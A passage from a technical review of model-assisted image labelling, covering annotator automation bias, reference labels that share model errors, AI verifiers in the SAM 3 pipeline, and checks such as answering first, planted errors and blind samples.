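According to these figures, manual labels were slightly better image for image, but they took about 10 hours, compared with 4 to 5 hours for the assisted set. In 4 to 5 hours, the team could have labelled about 160 to 200 images by hand. The paper reports no model trained on that many manual labels, but the 0.84 from 200 mostly or partly manual images suggests that, for equal labelling time, the larger assisted set would have produced a better model.

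Even this modest conclusion is uncertain, because the paper also reports an F1 score of 0.71 for a model trained on 400 manually labelled images, and describes the assisted model as a drastic improvement on it. The two manual scores lead to opposite conclusions about which labels were better, so the study is weak evidence for either.

Evidence from comparisons at equal annotation time is also limited. The equal-time test of RootPainter found no statistically significant difference between correcting and labelling by hand. Sporring reviews an experiment on surgical videos that compared a model trained in a correction loop with one trained on labels collected at the start. Which model did better depended on the annotation budget and on a weighting used in training, and with one of the smaller budgets, the loop could give a worse model.

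### When the reference shares the model's mistakes

All these comparisons depend on the reference labels. If they contain the same mistakes as the model's predictions, annotators score higher by copying those mistakes than by correcting them.

Suppose 100 images in a set of 1,000 have wrong reference labels, and a model trained on similar labels makes the same 100 mistakes. Annotators working alone label 80% of all images correctly. With the model's help, they do equally well on the 900 images with correct reference labels, but on the other 100 they change half of their right answers to the model's wrong one. The task has only two possible answers, so every wrong answer on those 100 images matches the reference.

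| Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 correctly labelled images | 720 | 720 |
| Right answers on the 100 mislabelled images | 80 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Measured accuracy | 74% | 78% |

Assistance lowers the true accuracy by 4 percentage points but appears to raise it by 4.

The same thing can happen with outlines. If many people made the reference by editing the same proposals, it may have the same 3.5 mm shared error as the assisted outlines in the first table. Measured against this reference, the assisted outlines would have a typical error of only 1 mm. The manual outlines, which are actually more accurate, would have a typical error of √(3.5² + 3²) = 4.6 mm.

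The nuclei dataset shows how hard it is to avoid the problem. Hou and colleagues tested a network against corrected Mask R-CNN labels. They chose Mask R-CNN partly because its design differed from the tested network's, which should prevent bias. However, they had trained both networks on the same data, so both may have learned the same mistakes. The tested network had a Dice score of 0.79 with the corrected labels, slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 between students who labelled from scratch. The network may have been that good, or the labels may have kept some errors that both networks made.

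*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware, also scores detectors against boxes made by a model. It warns that these scores compare detectors with each other but don't measure how accurate they are. Even the comparison may be unfair, since a detector that resembles the model that made the boxes would have an advantage.

### The knee X-ray study

The experiment by Baltay and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference labels can affect the apparent benefit of assistance. The 51 students judged 50 knee X-rays with and without a classifier's help, in random order and 28 days apart. The classifier was trained on labels from a public repository, and the researchers chose the images so that its predictions differed from those labels on 15 of the 50.

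A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's predictions or the students' answers. They used the standard scale for osteoarthritis, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), on which grade 1 means doubtful. None of the 50 images was labelled grade 1 in the repository, but the panel gave 23 of them that grade. The main analysis therefore compared the students with the panel on the other 27 images.

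With the repository labels, the rise in accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% was statistically significant (p = 0.002). With the panel's, the rise from 78.4% to 80.8% was not (p = 0.178). Students also had to give an answer before seeing the classifier's, so the researchers could count how often it changed their minds:

| Reference and images | Wrong answers changed to right | Right answers changed to wrong | Net gain |
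|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, all 50 | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
| Repository, 23 doubtful images | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| Repository, 27 clear images | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| Panel, 27 clear images | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Most of the apparent benefit came from the images the panel could not place in either class. On those images, the classifier moved students towards the repository's label, and the scoring counted this as an improvement. On the clear images, the gain was much smaller with either set of reference labels, and with the panel's it was only just significant in this before-and-after comparison (p = 0.046).

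Leaving out the doubtful images therefore had a larger effect than relabelling the clear ones. The researchers also kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones either all as healthy or all as osteoarthritis. They found no significant benefit from the classifier in either case.

The study does not show that the classifier and the repository shared a bias, as they did in the worked example. On the 28 images where the panel's verdict differed from the repository's label, the classifier matched the repository on 17, or 61%. On the other 22 images, it matched on 18, or 82%. If the classifier had learned the repository's mistakes, it should have matched the repository more often on the disputed images. The researchers had also fixed the number and type of the classifier's errors in advance, so its errors on this set don't show which mistakes it would normally make.

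The study also doesn't show that the panel was right. Before discussing the images, its three members agreed on the exact grade little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their grades were also higher on average than those in the repository, so the two sets of grades may reflect different thresholds. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the result depends on which of two expert references is used.

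The choice of reference labels also changed how much the students seemed to over-rely on the classifier. With the repository labels, they accepted a wrong prediction in 15.6% of their judgements. Leaving out the doubtful images reduced this to 11.4%, and switching to the panel's labels reduced it to 7.8%. An estimate of automation bias can therefore halve when only the reference labels change.

### Detector scores on relabelled benchmarks

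The same problem arises with detectors when their training and test labels follow the labelling habits of one dataset. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on the original labels of four datasets and on more complete labels they had made themselves. The table gives average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, for two of the datasets.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
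|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On COCO, every score fell, mainly because the new labels include many small objects that the detectors miss. Only two pairs of neighbouring detectors swapped places in the ranking. On Pascal VOC, scores fell similarly and there was one swap. Both results support the researchers' conclusion that rankings stay largely the same.

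The KITTI results do not fit that conclusion. Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first, and RT-DETR's score dropped by 51 points. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had trained on KITTI's original labels, while the other three, which find objects from a text description, had not. The trained detectors had probably learned which objects KITTI's annotators tended to leave out. Leaving out the same objects would have helped their scores on the original test labels, while Grounding DINO would have lost points for finding them.

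On Cityscapes, all six scores rose with the new labels. Grounding DINO gained the most, almost 10 points, and moved from fourth place to second. A ranking on incomplete labels is therefore most reliable when the detectors have had similar training, and less reliable when one was trained on the dataset's own labels and another was trained elsewhere.

The new labels are also an imperfect reference. They miss far fewer objects, but experts found clearly wrong classes in 3.0% to 4.4% of them, compared with 1.4% to 3.9% of the originals. These differences were not statistically significant, so relabelling made the labels more complete but did not measurably improve class accuracy. On KITTI, the new labels also cover the "don't care" regions, so part of the drop in the trained detectors' scores comes from a different rule about what to label, not from mistakes in the original labels.

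## Can another model do the accepting and rejecting?

An *AI verifier*, a model trained to accept or reject another model's proposals, can do much of this work if it has many human answers to the same question to learn from. In Meta's SAM 3 project, AI verifiers were about as accurate as individual reviewers and roughly doubled the speed of labelling. People still had to add missing masks, and a verifier trained on people's answers can also learn to miss the same things they do.

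### From a phrase to finished masks

Each job in the SAM 3 labelling pipeline pairs one image with one short phrase and has up to five steps:

1. A language model describes the image and extracts phrases from the description.
2. A second model, usually the current SAM 3, proposes masks for the objects that match a phrase.
3. A reviewer accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A reviewer checks whether any matching object still lacks a mask.
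5. If so, a person adds the missing masks by clicking on the objects with the original SAM. A crowd of inseparable objects can share one group mask.

Jobs that pass step 4 skip the last step. In the first phase, people did both checks, and each reviewer worked on only one of them.

Many of the phrases name something that is not in the image. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the pipeline might test the phrase "tabby cat" and keep it if SAM 3 wrongly outlines the cat. The correct label for that phrase is no mask. These negative phrases make up 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in the high-quality dataset.

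### Turning people's answers into a verifier

Carion and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a general model that reads images and text, on people's answers from steps 3 and 4. For the mask check, Llama is given the image with a box around the object, a close-up with the mask drawn on it, and a short version of the human guidelines. It then picks one of five answers. For the completeness check, it is given the image with boxes around all the accepted objects and picks one of six answers.

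The team first trained a single model on more than 200 million examples from both checks. Some examples came from the correction step, where a mask that a person had added served as an example of a good mask, and a finished job served as an example of complete labelling. The team then trained this model further on about 10 million high-quality human answers to make two verifiers, one for each check. If a person overlooked an object while correcting an image, the completeness verifier still learned from that image as an example of complete labelling.

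| Phase | Who did the checking | Pairs added | Times SAM 3 was retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 4.3 million | Not applicable |
| 2 | People and AI verifiers | 122 million | 6 |
| 3 | Mostly AI verifiers | 19.5 million | 7 |
| 4 (video) | People | 134,000 | Not reported |

Phase 3 extended the work from 5 to 15 kinds of image source, and the team updated the verifiers three times. In the new domains, the mask verifier was typically as accurate as people without any new training data. The completeness verifier was typically worse than people until it was trained on a few thousand human answers from the new domain. A ragged mask probably looks much the same in any kind of picture, whereas finding a missing object requires recognising every object of that kind.

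### Accuracy against people

To test the verifiers, Carion and colleagues used jobs that several people had reviewed. They set aside one person's answer and treated the majority vote of the others as correct.

| Check | One person | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mask quality | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Completeness | 81.8% | 81.1% |

These figures measure agreement with a majority, which may be wrong. A model trained on many people's answers averages out their individual mistakes, so it can predict the majority better than one person can, even if it detects nothing that people miss. If most reviewers accept slightly loose masks, a verifier that also accepts them counts as correct.

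Accuracy also combines two errors with different consequences. If a verifier rejects a good mask, the completeness check should send the job to a person, who loses some time. If the verifier accepts a bad mask, the mask can enter the dataset without anyone looking at it again.

### Where the time savings came from

The team timed four ways of labelling the same food and drink images. For this test, neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on food and drink. The table gives the average seconds per image-phrase pair.

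| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average for the dataset's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual labelling | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| One person corrects proposed masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| Separate checks and correction, all by people | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifiers check, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Showing proposals to a single annotator saved only 4 seconds on average. Splitting the work into separate checks saved another 36 seconds, and replacing the human checkers with AI verifiers saved 27 more. This last step is the reported doubling of speed.

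About 21 of those last 27 seconds came from phrases with no matching object. If half of the phrases had matched something, the average would have fallen from 118.5 to 79 seconds, a speed-up of 1.5 times. For a project that labels only objects known to be present, the speed-up would have been 1.4 times.

Carion and colleagues conclude that all four methods give labels of similar quality, but they infer this from the verifiers' accuracy without comparing the finished labels. For video, they timed only manual labelling and the all-human pipeline. The pipeline took 40% longer per video than manual labelling but yielded 9% more tracked objects, perhaps because the proposals helped annotators notice objects they would otherwise have missed.

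### Training on labels that no person has checked

The SAM 3 team also compared models trained on different mixtures of data. They scored each model out of 100, combining how well it recognises that an object is present with how well its masks fit.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 23.7 |
| Public datasets and fully automatic labels | 32.8 |
| Public datasets and high-quality labels | 45.5 |
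| All three | 47.4 |

The high-quality labels helped far more. Human checking explains only part of the difference, because that set also resembles the test images more closely and AI verifiers approved some of its labels.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of checking. The researchers left food and drink out of the training data for SAM 3 and the AI verifiers, then prepared food labels in three ways: unchecked, checked by the AI verifiers, and checked and corrected by people. They mixed each set in equal parts with high-quality labels of other subjects and trained a model further on the mixture. The unchecked labels helped a little. The AI-checked labels gave slightly worse results than the human-checked ones at first, but the difference disappeared as the amount of data grew.

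When the researchers trained on the food labels alone, all three models did worse, and the model trained on AI-checked labels fell further behind the one trained on human labels. Carion and colleagues attribute this mainly to missed objects, since nobody had added masks to the automatic labels. The success of the automatic labels therefore depended partly on also training with high-quality labels for images of other subjects.

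### Taurus: a language model reviews CT scans

In *Taurus*, Hu and Sharma (2026) tested a general language model as a reviewer of labels for the aorta and its branches in CT scans, without training it on people's accept/reject answers. An automated program made the first labels. The language model then inspected images of them, edited them with a fixed set of commands, and marked each scan as fine, fixed or in need of a person. Hu and Sharma hid the human labels for 939 scans from six public datasets and used them only for scoring.

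They built three versions of the system:

- In Taurus-base, the program uses fixed rules and the language model has to find the errors itself.
- In Taurus-tuned, the program also uses techniques that had worked for a *free-form agent*, a language model that writes its own code to label each scan.
- In Taurus-hybrid, the program also smooths the labels and looks for large errors, such as an aneurysm drawn at half its size. If it finds one, it gives the language model a multiple-choice question with possible corrections drawn on the scan.

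The table covers 38 test scans. Scores run from 0 to 1 and mostly measure overlap with the human labels.

| System | Median score before review | Median score after review | Median change per scan | Model cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taurus-base | 0.321 | 0.410 | 0.000 | $0.20 |
| Taurus-tuned | 0.620 | 0.704 | 0.000 | $0.75 |
| Taurus-hybrid | 0.647 | 0.805 | +0.025 | $1.22 |
| Free-form agent (Claude Opus 5.5) | Not applicable | 0.802 | Not applicable | $2.71 |

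The medians before and after review overstate how much the reviewer helped on a typical scan. In the first two versions, it improved 11 of the 38 scans and left most of the others unchanged. In Taurus-hybrid, it improved 24 and made 5 worse. The language model was much better at choosing between prepared corrections than at finding errors unaided. The test favours Taurus-hybrid, though, because Hu and Sharma designed it after studying earlier results on the same 38 scans.

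The reviewer was also poor at identifying the scans that needed human review. The researchers measured this in Taurus-base with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.82 and 0.85 on two datasets but only 0.50 to 0.63 on the other four. Someone who checked only the flagged scans would miss most of the subtle failures.

### Models trained on Taurus labels

Hu and Sharma then trained segmentation models on labels from Taurus-base and tested them against human labels. Results are available for two datasets, one with outlines of whole aneurysms and one with labels for the blood channel and calcium deposits.

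| Training labels | Aneurysm outline | Blood channel and calcium |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.975 | 0.804 |
| Automated, before review | 0.583 | 0.507 |
| Automated, after review | 0.699 | 0.522 |
| Automated, without the flagged scans | 0.555 | 0.679 |

The language model's edits helped on the aneurysm outlines but hardly at all on the second dataset, and the trained models still scored far below those trained on human labels. When the researchers ran Taurus starting from the human labels, a model trained on the resulting outlines scored 0.977. The large gap for outlines therefore comes from errors in the recovered labels, not from the training method.

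Leaving out the flagged scans had opposite effects on the two datasets. For the outlines, it cut the training set from 130 scans to 56 and lowered the score. On the second dataset, it cut the training set from 78 scans to 40 but raised the average score, although the score for a typical test scan barely improved. The average probably rose because the reviewer had flagged the scans that the program had labelled with the wrong orientation.

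The researchers have not trained models on labels from Taurus-tuned or Taurus-hybrid. Those labels are much closer to the human ones, so the gap may be smaller. They also did not test Taurus with a cheaper language model or give the free-form agent the same tools, and no expert reviewed the labels.

### What a second checker adds

Adding a second checker helps most when the two make different mistakes. If one checker accepts a share a₁ of the wrong labels, the other a share a₂, and their errors are independent, the share that passes both is a₁ × a₂. With two checkers that each accept 20%, only 4% of wrong labels survive. If the checkers have the same rate a and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share is:

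share accepted by both = a² + ρ × a × (1 − a)

At ρ = 0 this is a², and at ρ = 1 it is a, so the second checker catches nothing new.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 wrong proposals, 800 of them obvious errors and 200 plausible ones. A person accepts 5% of the obvious errors (40) and 80% of the plausible ones (160), or 200 in total. The table compares three possible second checkers, each of which would also accept 200 of the 1,000 if it worked alone.

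| Second checker | Correlation ρ | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 200 |
| Accepts 20% of errors of either kind | 0 | 40 |
| Accepts 5% of obvious and 80% of plausible errors | 0.56 | 130 |
| Always gives the answer most people would give | 0.75 | 160 |

The last checker is a verifier that has learned to be as lenient as people are. Most people reject the obvious errors and accept the plausible ones, so it rejects all 800 obvious errors and accepts all 200 plausible ones. It removes the person's 40 careless mistakes but none of the 160 plausible ones. However, it would score 100% on these proposals in a test that treats the majority vote as correct.

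If this verifier replaces the person, 200 wrong labels still get through, but all of them are now plausible errors. Such errors are consistent, so the next model is more likely to learn them.

A second checker also rejects some good labels. If each rejects 5% of the right proposals independently, about 10% fail at least one check.

SAM 3's verifiers catch some of SAM 3's own mistakes. On test images, SAM 3 alone scored 54.0. The score rose to 61.2 when the completeness verifier judged whether the object was present, and to 62.3 when the masks that the mask verifier rejected were also removed. People scored 72.8. These gains show that the verifiers are partly independent of the model that made the proposals, but not that they are independent of the people whose answers were used to train them.

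### Other tests from 2026

Later projects provide some independent evidence, although none repeats the SAM 3 experiment. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (Sahoo and Gkioxari, 2026) describes a fully automatic pipeline for requests such as "where can I safely store the knife?". Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the requests and decided whether each mask matched its request, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps.

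When people reviewed some of the output, they made the same decision as the verifier on about 70% of the examples. Seeing the verifier's suggested decision may have raised agreement, but having to reject near-duplicates lowered it. The verifier typically accepted masks that covered only some of the right objects, such as two of several suitcases sturdy enough to stand on.

In *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, people checked the decisions of a panel of verifiers. Of the disagreements over masks, 55.8% were false rejections and 44.2% were false acceptances. The human reviewers approved roughly four-fifths of what they rated. If the same share of these masks was correct, there were four times as many correct masks as wrong ones. The panel would then have accepted wrong masks at about three times the rate at which it rejected correct ones, even though it made more false rejections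 than false acceptances.

*RSReasoner* (2026), a dataset of aerial and satellite images, used a verifier chosen to limit false acceptances. The verifier scored written queries about objects whose masks people had already inspected, and kept 106,610 of 147,472. People then checked a random sample of 6,523 accepted queries and passed 95.5%. In an earlier sample of 503 queries, 9.3% had been invalid. If that sample was typical, the verifier roughly halved the error rate by rejecting about 65% of the invalid queries, but it also rejected about 24% of the valid ones.

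A model trained on human reviews also learns from any mistakes the reviewer made in haste. For *OpenVeil* (2026), a tool that hides people in videos, language-model agents proposed boxes, one of the researchers reviewed every training frame, and the team trained a verifier on the result. Across all the logged reviews, the median time was 0.6 seconds per frame. The reviewer removed 1,763 boxes and added 18. The small number of additions is weak evidence that the proposals missed very few people, because a reviewer working this fast could have overlooked some.

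Training a checker on deliberately created errors is one way to keep it from learning people's leniency. *Audit After Segmentation* (2026) treated existing masks as perfect, then enlarged them, shrank them or moved them to the wrong object, so the exact IoU of every flawed mask could be calculated without anyone judging it. A checker trained this way can still inherit errors from the original masks, and it may miss kinds of mistake it was not trained on.

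*Contrastive Mask Fidelity* (2026) uses a separate model to compare a person's mask with a predicted one on aerial and satellite images, treating neither as correct by default. For each mask, the model takes two versions of the image, one with only the masked area kept and one with that area erased. It does not learn from the project's accept/reject answers, but it may share weaknesses with the model that made the prediction if both learned from similar images.

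## What reduces the bias while keeping the time saved?

Asking annotators for their own answer before they see the proposal makes them follow it less, and marking boxes where the model's confidence is low makes their corrections slightly better. In experiments, neither step slowed the work, but the benefits were modest. Planted errors and blind samples mainly measure the bias, and they are supported more by reasoning than by tests.

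### Answering before seeing the proposal

An annotator who chooses a class before seeing the model's choice cannot copy it, but can still use it to check their own. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them.

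| Measure | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, so answering first added no measurable time.

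The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer largely ignored it afterwards. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Answering first therefore raised their accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by 2 points when the AI was right. At those rates, it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time, though the break-even point is very uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

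The display put a red triangle beside any finding that the AI gave a confidence of at least 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above that cut-off gives a clearer view of the bias. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for radiologists who answered first. The second group hardly revised their answers after seeing the AI's results, so most of their 15-point rise must reflect the X-rays themselves. The triangle therefore seems to account for about 13 of the 28 points in the first group. The bias was concentrated in findings that were not urgent for the animal's health, which suggests that routine labelling may also be at risk, because no single answer feels important.

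Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger effect among 199 crowd workers, who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These measures, called *cognitive forcing*, make people think before they accept an answer.

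When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. On those meals, they picked the right ingredient 8% of the time without forcing and 27% with it, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with and without forcing (57% and 56%), which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so any interruption may help. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors.

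However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The students in the knee X-ray study also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and still changed some right answers to wrong ones.

Having annotators answer before they see the model's proposal suits class labels, which take one click. For boxes and masks, annotators would have to do all the drawing by hand first, so the proposal would save little time.

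### Drawing first and letting the model adjust the box

One compromise for boxes is to have the annotator draw a rough box and the model adjust it. *Snapper* (Williams, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon tool that works this way. The annotator drags a loose box around an object, and when they release the mouse, a model moves the sides to the object's edges. The annotator chooses which objects to label and what to call them, so the model can influence only the extent of the box.

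Eighteen professional annotators tried the tool, nine with the real model and nine with a version that snapped to the dataset's existing boxes. The reported time saving of 39% combines both versions. With the real model, annotators took 47.1 seconds per image, compared with 81.7 by hand, and the mean IoU was 0.83, compared with 0.84. IoU rose from 0.86 to 0.90 on large objects but fell from 0.66 to 0.58 on the smallest ones. One annotator complained that the tool's boxes cut off people's heads and arms.

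The actual saving may be less than 26 seconds per image. The time for manual work is an average over all 18 annotators, but the nine with the real model may have been quicker workers, since they were faster even than the nine whose tool snapped to the correct box (63.4 seconds). Across both versions, the tool cut the time spent drawing and adjusting boxes from about 19 to 11 seconds per image, which explains only 8 of the 26 seconds saved.

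Williams and colleagues did not measure bias, and they acknowledge that annotators might have drawn different boxes without the tool. Their accuracy scores also leave out objects that nobody boxed. Only one small study has therefore tested the speed of drawing first, and the claim that it protects against wrong classes and missed objects is based on reasoning rather than a test.

### Marking the boxes the model is unsure of

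Annotators could also spend their time better if they knew which proposals were doubtful. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* reports a randomised experiment from May 2026 in which 120 crowd workers each adjusted the proposed boxes in 15 street scenes. The detector estimated its uncertainty about each side of a box. For half of the participants, the software averaged the four estimates and coloured the whole box on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

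The researchers scored the boxes against their own careful relabelling of the images. Mean IoU was 0.869 for the detector's boxes, 0.883 after ordinary review and 0.890 after review with colours. The colours added 0.70 percentage points, about half the gain from ordinary review. They also cut the time per image by 7.2%, from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds.

Neither result is very firm. After adjustment for the quality of the starting boxes, the gain in quality shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.136), although it remained on the medium and difficult images. The time saving was significant in a simple one-sided test (p = 0.045) but not in a model that allowed for differences between participants (p = 0.086). On easy images, the colours made no significant difference.

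The evidence that the colours redirected people's effort is stronger. Without the colours, participants edited high-confidence boxes more often than low-confidence ones, but this pattern reversed when the colours were shown. The researchers warn that people may take a blue box as approved and stop checking it, which is harmful if a high-confidence box is wrong.

Suppose 100 boxes in a batch are badly placed, and reviewers without colours fix 60 of them. With colours, they fix 80% of the bad boxes marked red but only 40% of the other bad boxes. If 60 of the bad boxes are red, they fix 48 + 16 = 64. If only 40 are red, they fix 32 + 24 = 56, so the colours make the labels worse.

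The researchers suggest regularly asking people to check some of the blue boxes, but they did not test this. Participants could not change classes, and the scores covered only objects the detector had proposed, so the experiment provides no evidence about missed objects.

### Making correction as easy as acceptance

Compulsory typing made people reject fewer values in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, which suggests that rejecting a label should take no more effort than accepting it. One key could accept a proposal and another reject it, and a different person could then correct the rejected labels. The tool could also list classes in random order instead of putting the proposed one at the top.

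The effect of making rejection take extra effort has been tested, but the benefit of removing that effort is only inferred. People also reject more correct labels when rejecting is easier, so removing the effort should help most if a second person reviews the rejected labels and can restore the correct ones.

Offering several proposals is another way to make it easy to disagree with the model. Sporring reviews SPA, a medical-image tool that lets users choose among candidate masks. In a test with five people, SPA needed less interaction time than MedSAM, which refines a single mask. The reported result doesn't show whether having a choice made users less dependent on the model.

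Explaining the model's proposed label is less promising. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Most people can recognise an object faster than they can read an explanation of the model's label.

### Splitting the review into small questions

A broad question such as "Is this a pedestrian?" leaves each annotator to decide whether a cyclist or someone on a bench counts. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled pedestrians in KITTI, they compared this question with two narrower ones: whether the object was a real human, and what the person was doing. Eleven people answered each question. They calculated the probability that a box contained a pedestrian by multiplying the share of people who answered "human" by the share who answered that the person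 was walking, running or standing.

| Questions | Answers per box | Total time per box | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad question | 11 | 38 s | 0.41 |
| Two narrow questions | 22 | 57 s | 0.29 |
| Two narrow questions, with more answers where people disagreed | 33 | 78 s | 0.26 |

Each narrow question took 2.6 seconds to answer instead of 3.4, but the total time rose because there were twice as many answers. The last column shows how uncertain the resulting probabilities were. If 8 of 11 people say yes, for example, the share in the wider population could be anywhere from 43% to 90%.

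The broad question introduced several hundred more errors than the other methods. However, it had at most half as many answers, and the reference labels came from the same two narrow questions, which gave those questions an advantage. The study therefore provides clearer support for collecting more answers than for splitting the question.

Adding voters does not remove a bias they all share, though correcting the votes statistically can reduce it on average. Asking about proposed boxes also cannot reveal objects that have no box. The two detectors failed to propose 22% and 44% of the clearer errors in the original labels. Under looser rules that included smaller pedestrians, they missed up to 66% of the errors.

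### Planting errors to measure false acceptance

A project can mix some deliberately wrong labels in with the real proposals, count how many the annotators accept, and then remove them. This gives an estimate of the false acceptance rate, a. Planting labels that experts have already confirmed gives the false rejection rate, b, in the same way. If annotators accept a share A of the real proposals, the share of those proposals that were wrong is:

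m = (1 − b − A) / (1 − b − a)

With a = 0.20, b = 0.05 and A = 0.80, m is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Then ma / A = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, so 5% of the accepted labels are wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on how realistic the planted errors are. If annotators accept 20% of the planted errors but 50% of the model's real ones, the same acceptance rate means that m is 0.33 and 21% of the accepted labels are wrong. A difference this large is plausible, because the catch rate in Beck and colleagues' experiment varied a lot with the kind of error. Real mistakes from an earlier round therefore make better test items than invented ones.

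Researchers have used planted errors to study annotators, as in the pathology experiment with fake dividing cells. The advice to plant errors as a routine check is based on reasoning, as is the hope that doing so keeps annotators alert.

### Labelling a blind sample

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of images without seeing any proposals, then compare their labels with the assisted ones. Unlike cross-fold proposals, this comparison can expose a mistake repeated throughout the dataset.

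If 20 of 400 sampled labels are wrong, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021

The true rate is therefore probably between about 3% and 7%. That range is narrow enough for the dataset as a whole but far too wide for a rare class.

| Labels in the sample | Margin at a 5% error rate | Labels from a class that makes up 2% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 2 |
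| 400 | 2.1 points | 8 |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 32 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | 400 |

Even if all 8 labels from the rare class are right, the true error rate for that class could be as high as 31%. If ambulances matter to a project, the team should therefore draw a separate sample of images labelled "ambulance". The sample should also include images labelled "van", because some of them may show ambulances.

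The margin also holds only if errors are independent. If the 400 labels come from 40 images with ten objects each, and errors within an image have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to about 3 points. Sampling more images, with fewer labels from each, limits this increase.

Blind labels also contain mistakes. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024), 24 students marked small solar panels in aerial photographs. They missed real panels more often than they marked false ones in every condition, and did worse where panels were scarce. A single blind annotator would therefore underestimate the number of missed objects.

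Two blind annotators who work separately allow a better estimate of how many objects were missed. If one finds 80 objects, the other finds 75 and they have 60 in common, the second found 75% of the first one's objects. If that rate applies to all objects, there are 75 / 0.75 = 100 in total, of which the two together found 95 and missed 5. The real number missed is probably higher, because objects that are hard for one person tend to be hard for the other.

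Penquitt and colleagues report that finding a pedestrian and drawing a box takes 44 seconds, so 400 blind labels would take about 5 hours. The sampling arithmetic is standard, but the advice to audit labelling loops this way is an inference.

### Keeping the tested models out of the test labels

A test set made by reviewing a model's proposals can share that model's mistakes, which gives the model an unfair advantage over its competitors.

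In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its results from the start, and on 89% when they gave their own answers before seeing them. If these answers served as test labels, the AI would score 2 points higher with the first set, which could change a close ranking. Fogliato and colleagues did not use the answers this way, so the advice is inferred from the effect they measured.

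Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so labelling them by hand takes relatively little time. If that still takes too long, proposals from an unrelated model are safer than proposals from the models under test, as long as someone also searches each image for missed objects.

### Which form of labelling to choose

The best choice depends on how good the proposals are, how ambiguous the images are and what a mistake would cost.

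| Situation | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most proposals are right and the objects are clear | Verification, with a separate search for missed objects | Tested for speed |
| Proposals are roughly right but need adjusting | Correction, with doubtful boxes marked | Tested, mostly in small studies |
| Most proposals are wrong | Manual labelling, or drawing first and snapping | Simulations and one small user study |
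| Classes are ambiguous, or the labels should record disagreement | Manual labelling by several people | Reasoned from measured bias |
| A single error could be very costly | One assisted and one manual label, with a third person to settle differences | Reasoned |
| The labels will be used to test models | Manual labelling | Reasoned from measured bias |

Correcting a model's proposals is a poor substitute for labelling ambiguous images from scratch, even if annotators edit as heavily as those Gutiérrez and colleagues studied.

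Teams can weigh the harm from extra errors against the time saved. If assistance saves 20 seconds per label but adds one error per 100 labels, annotators save 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, for each extra error. That saving justifies mislabelling a chair in a large training set, but not an error in a tumour outline that a doctor will use for treatment.
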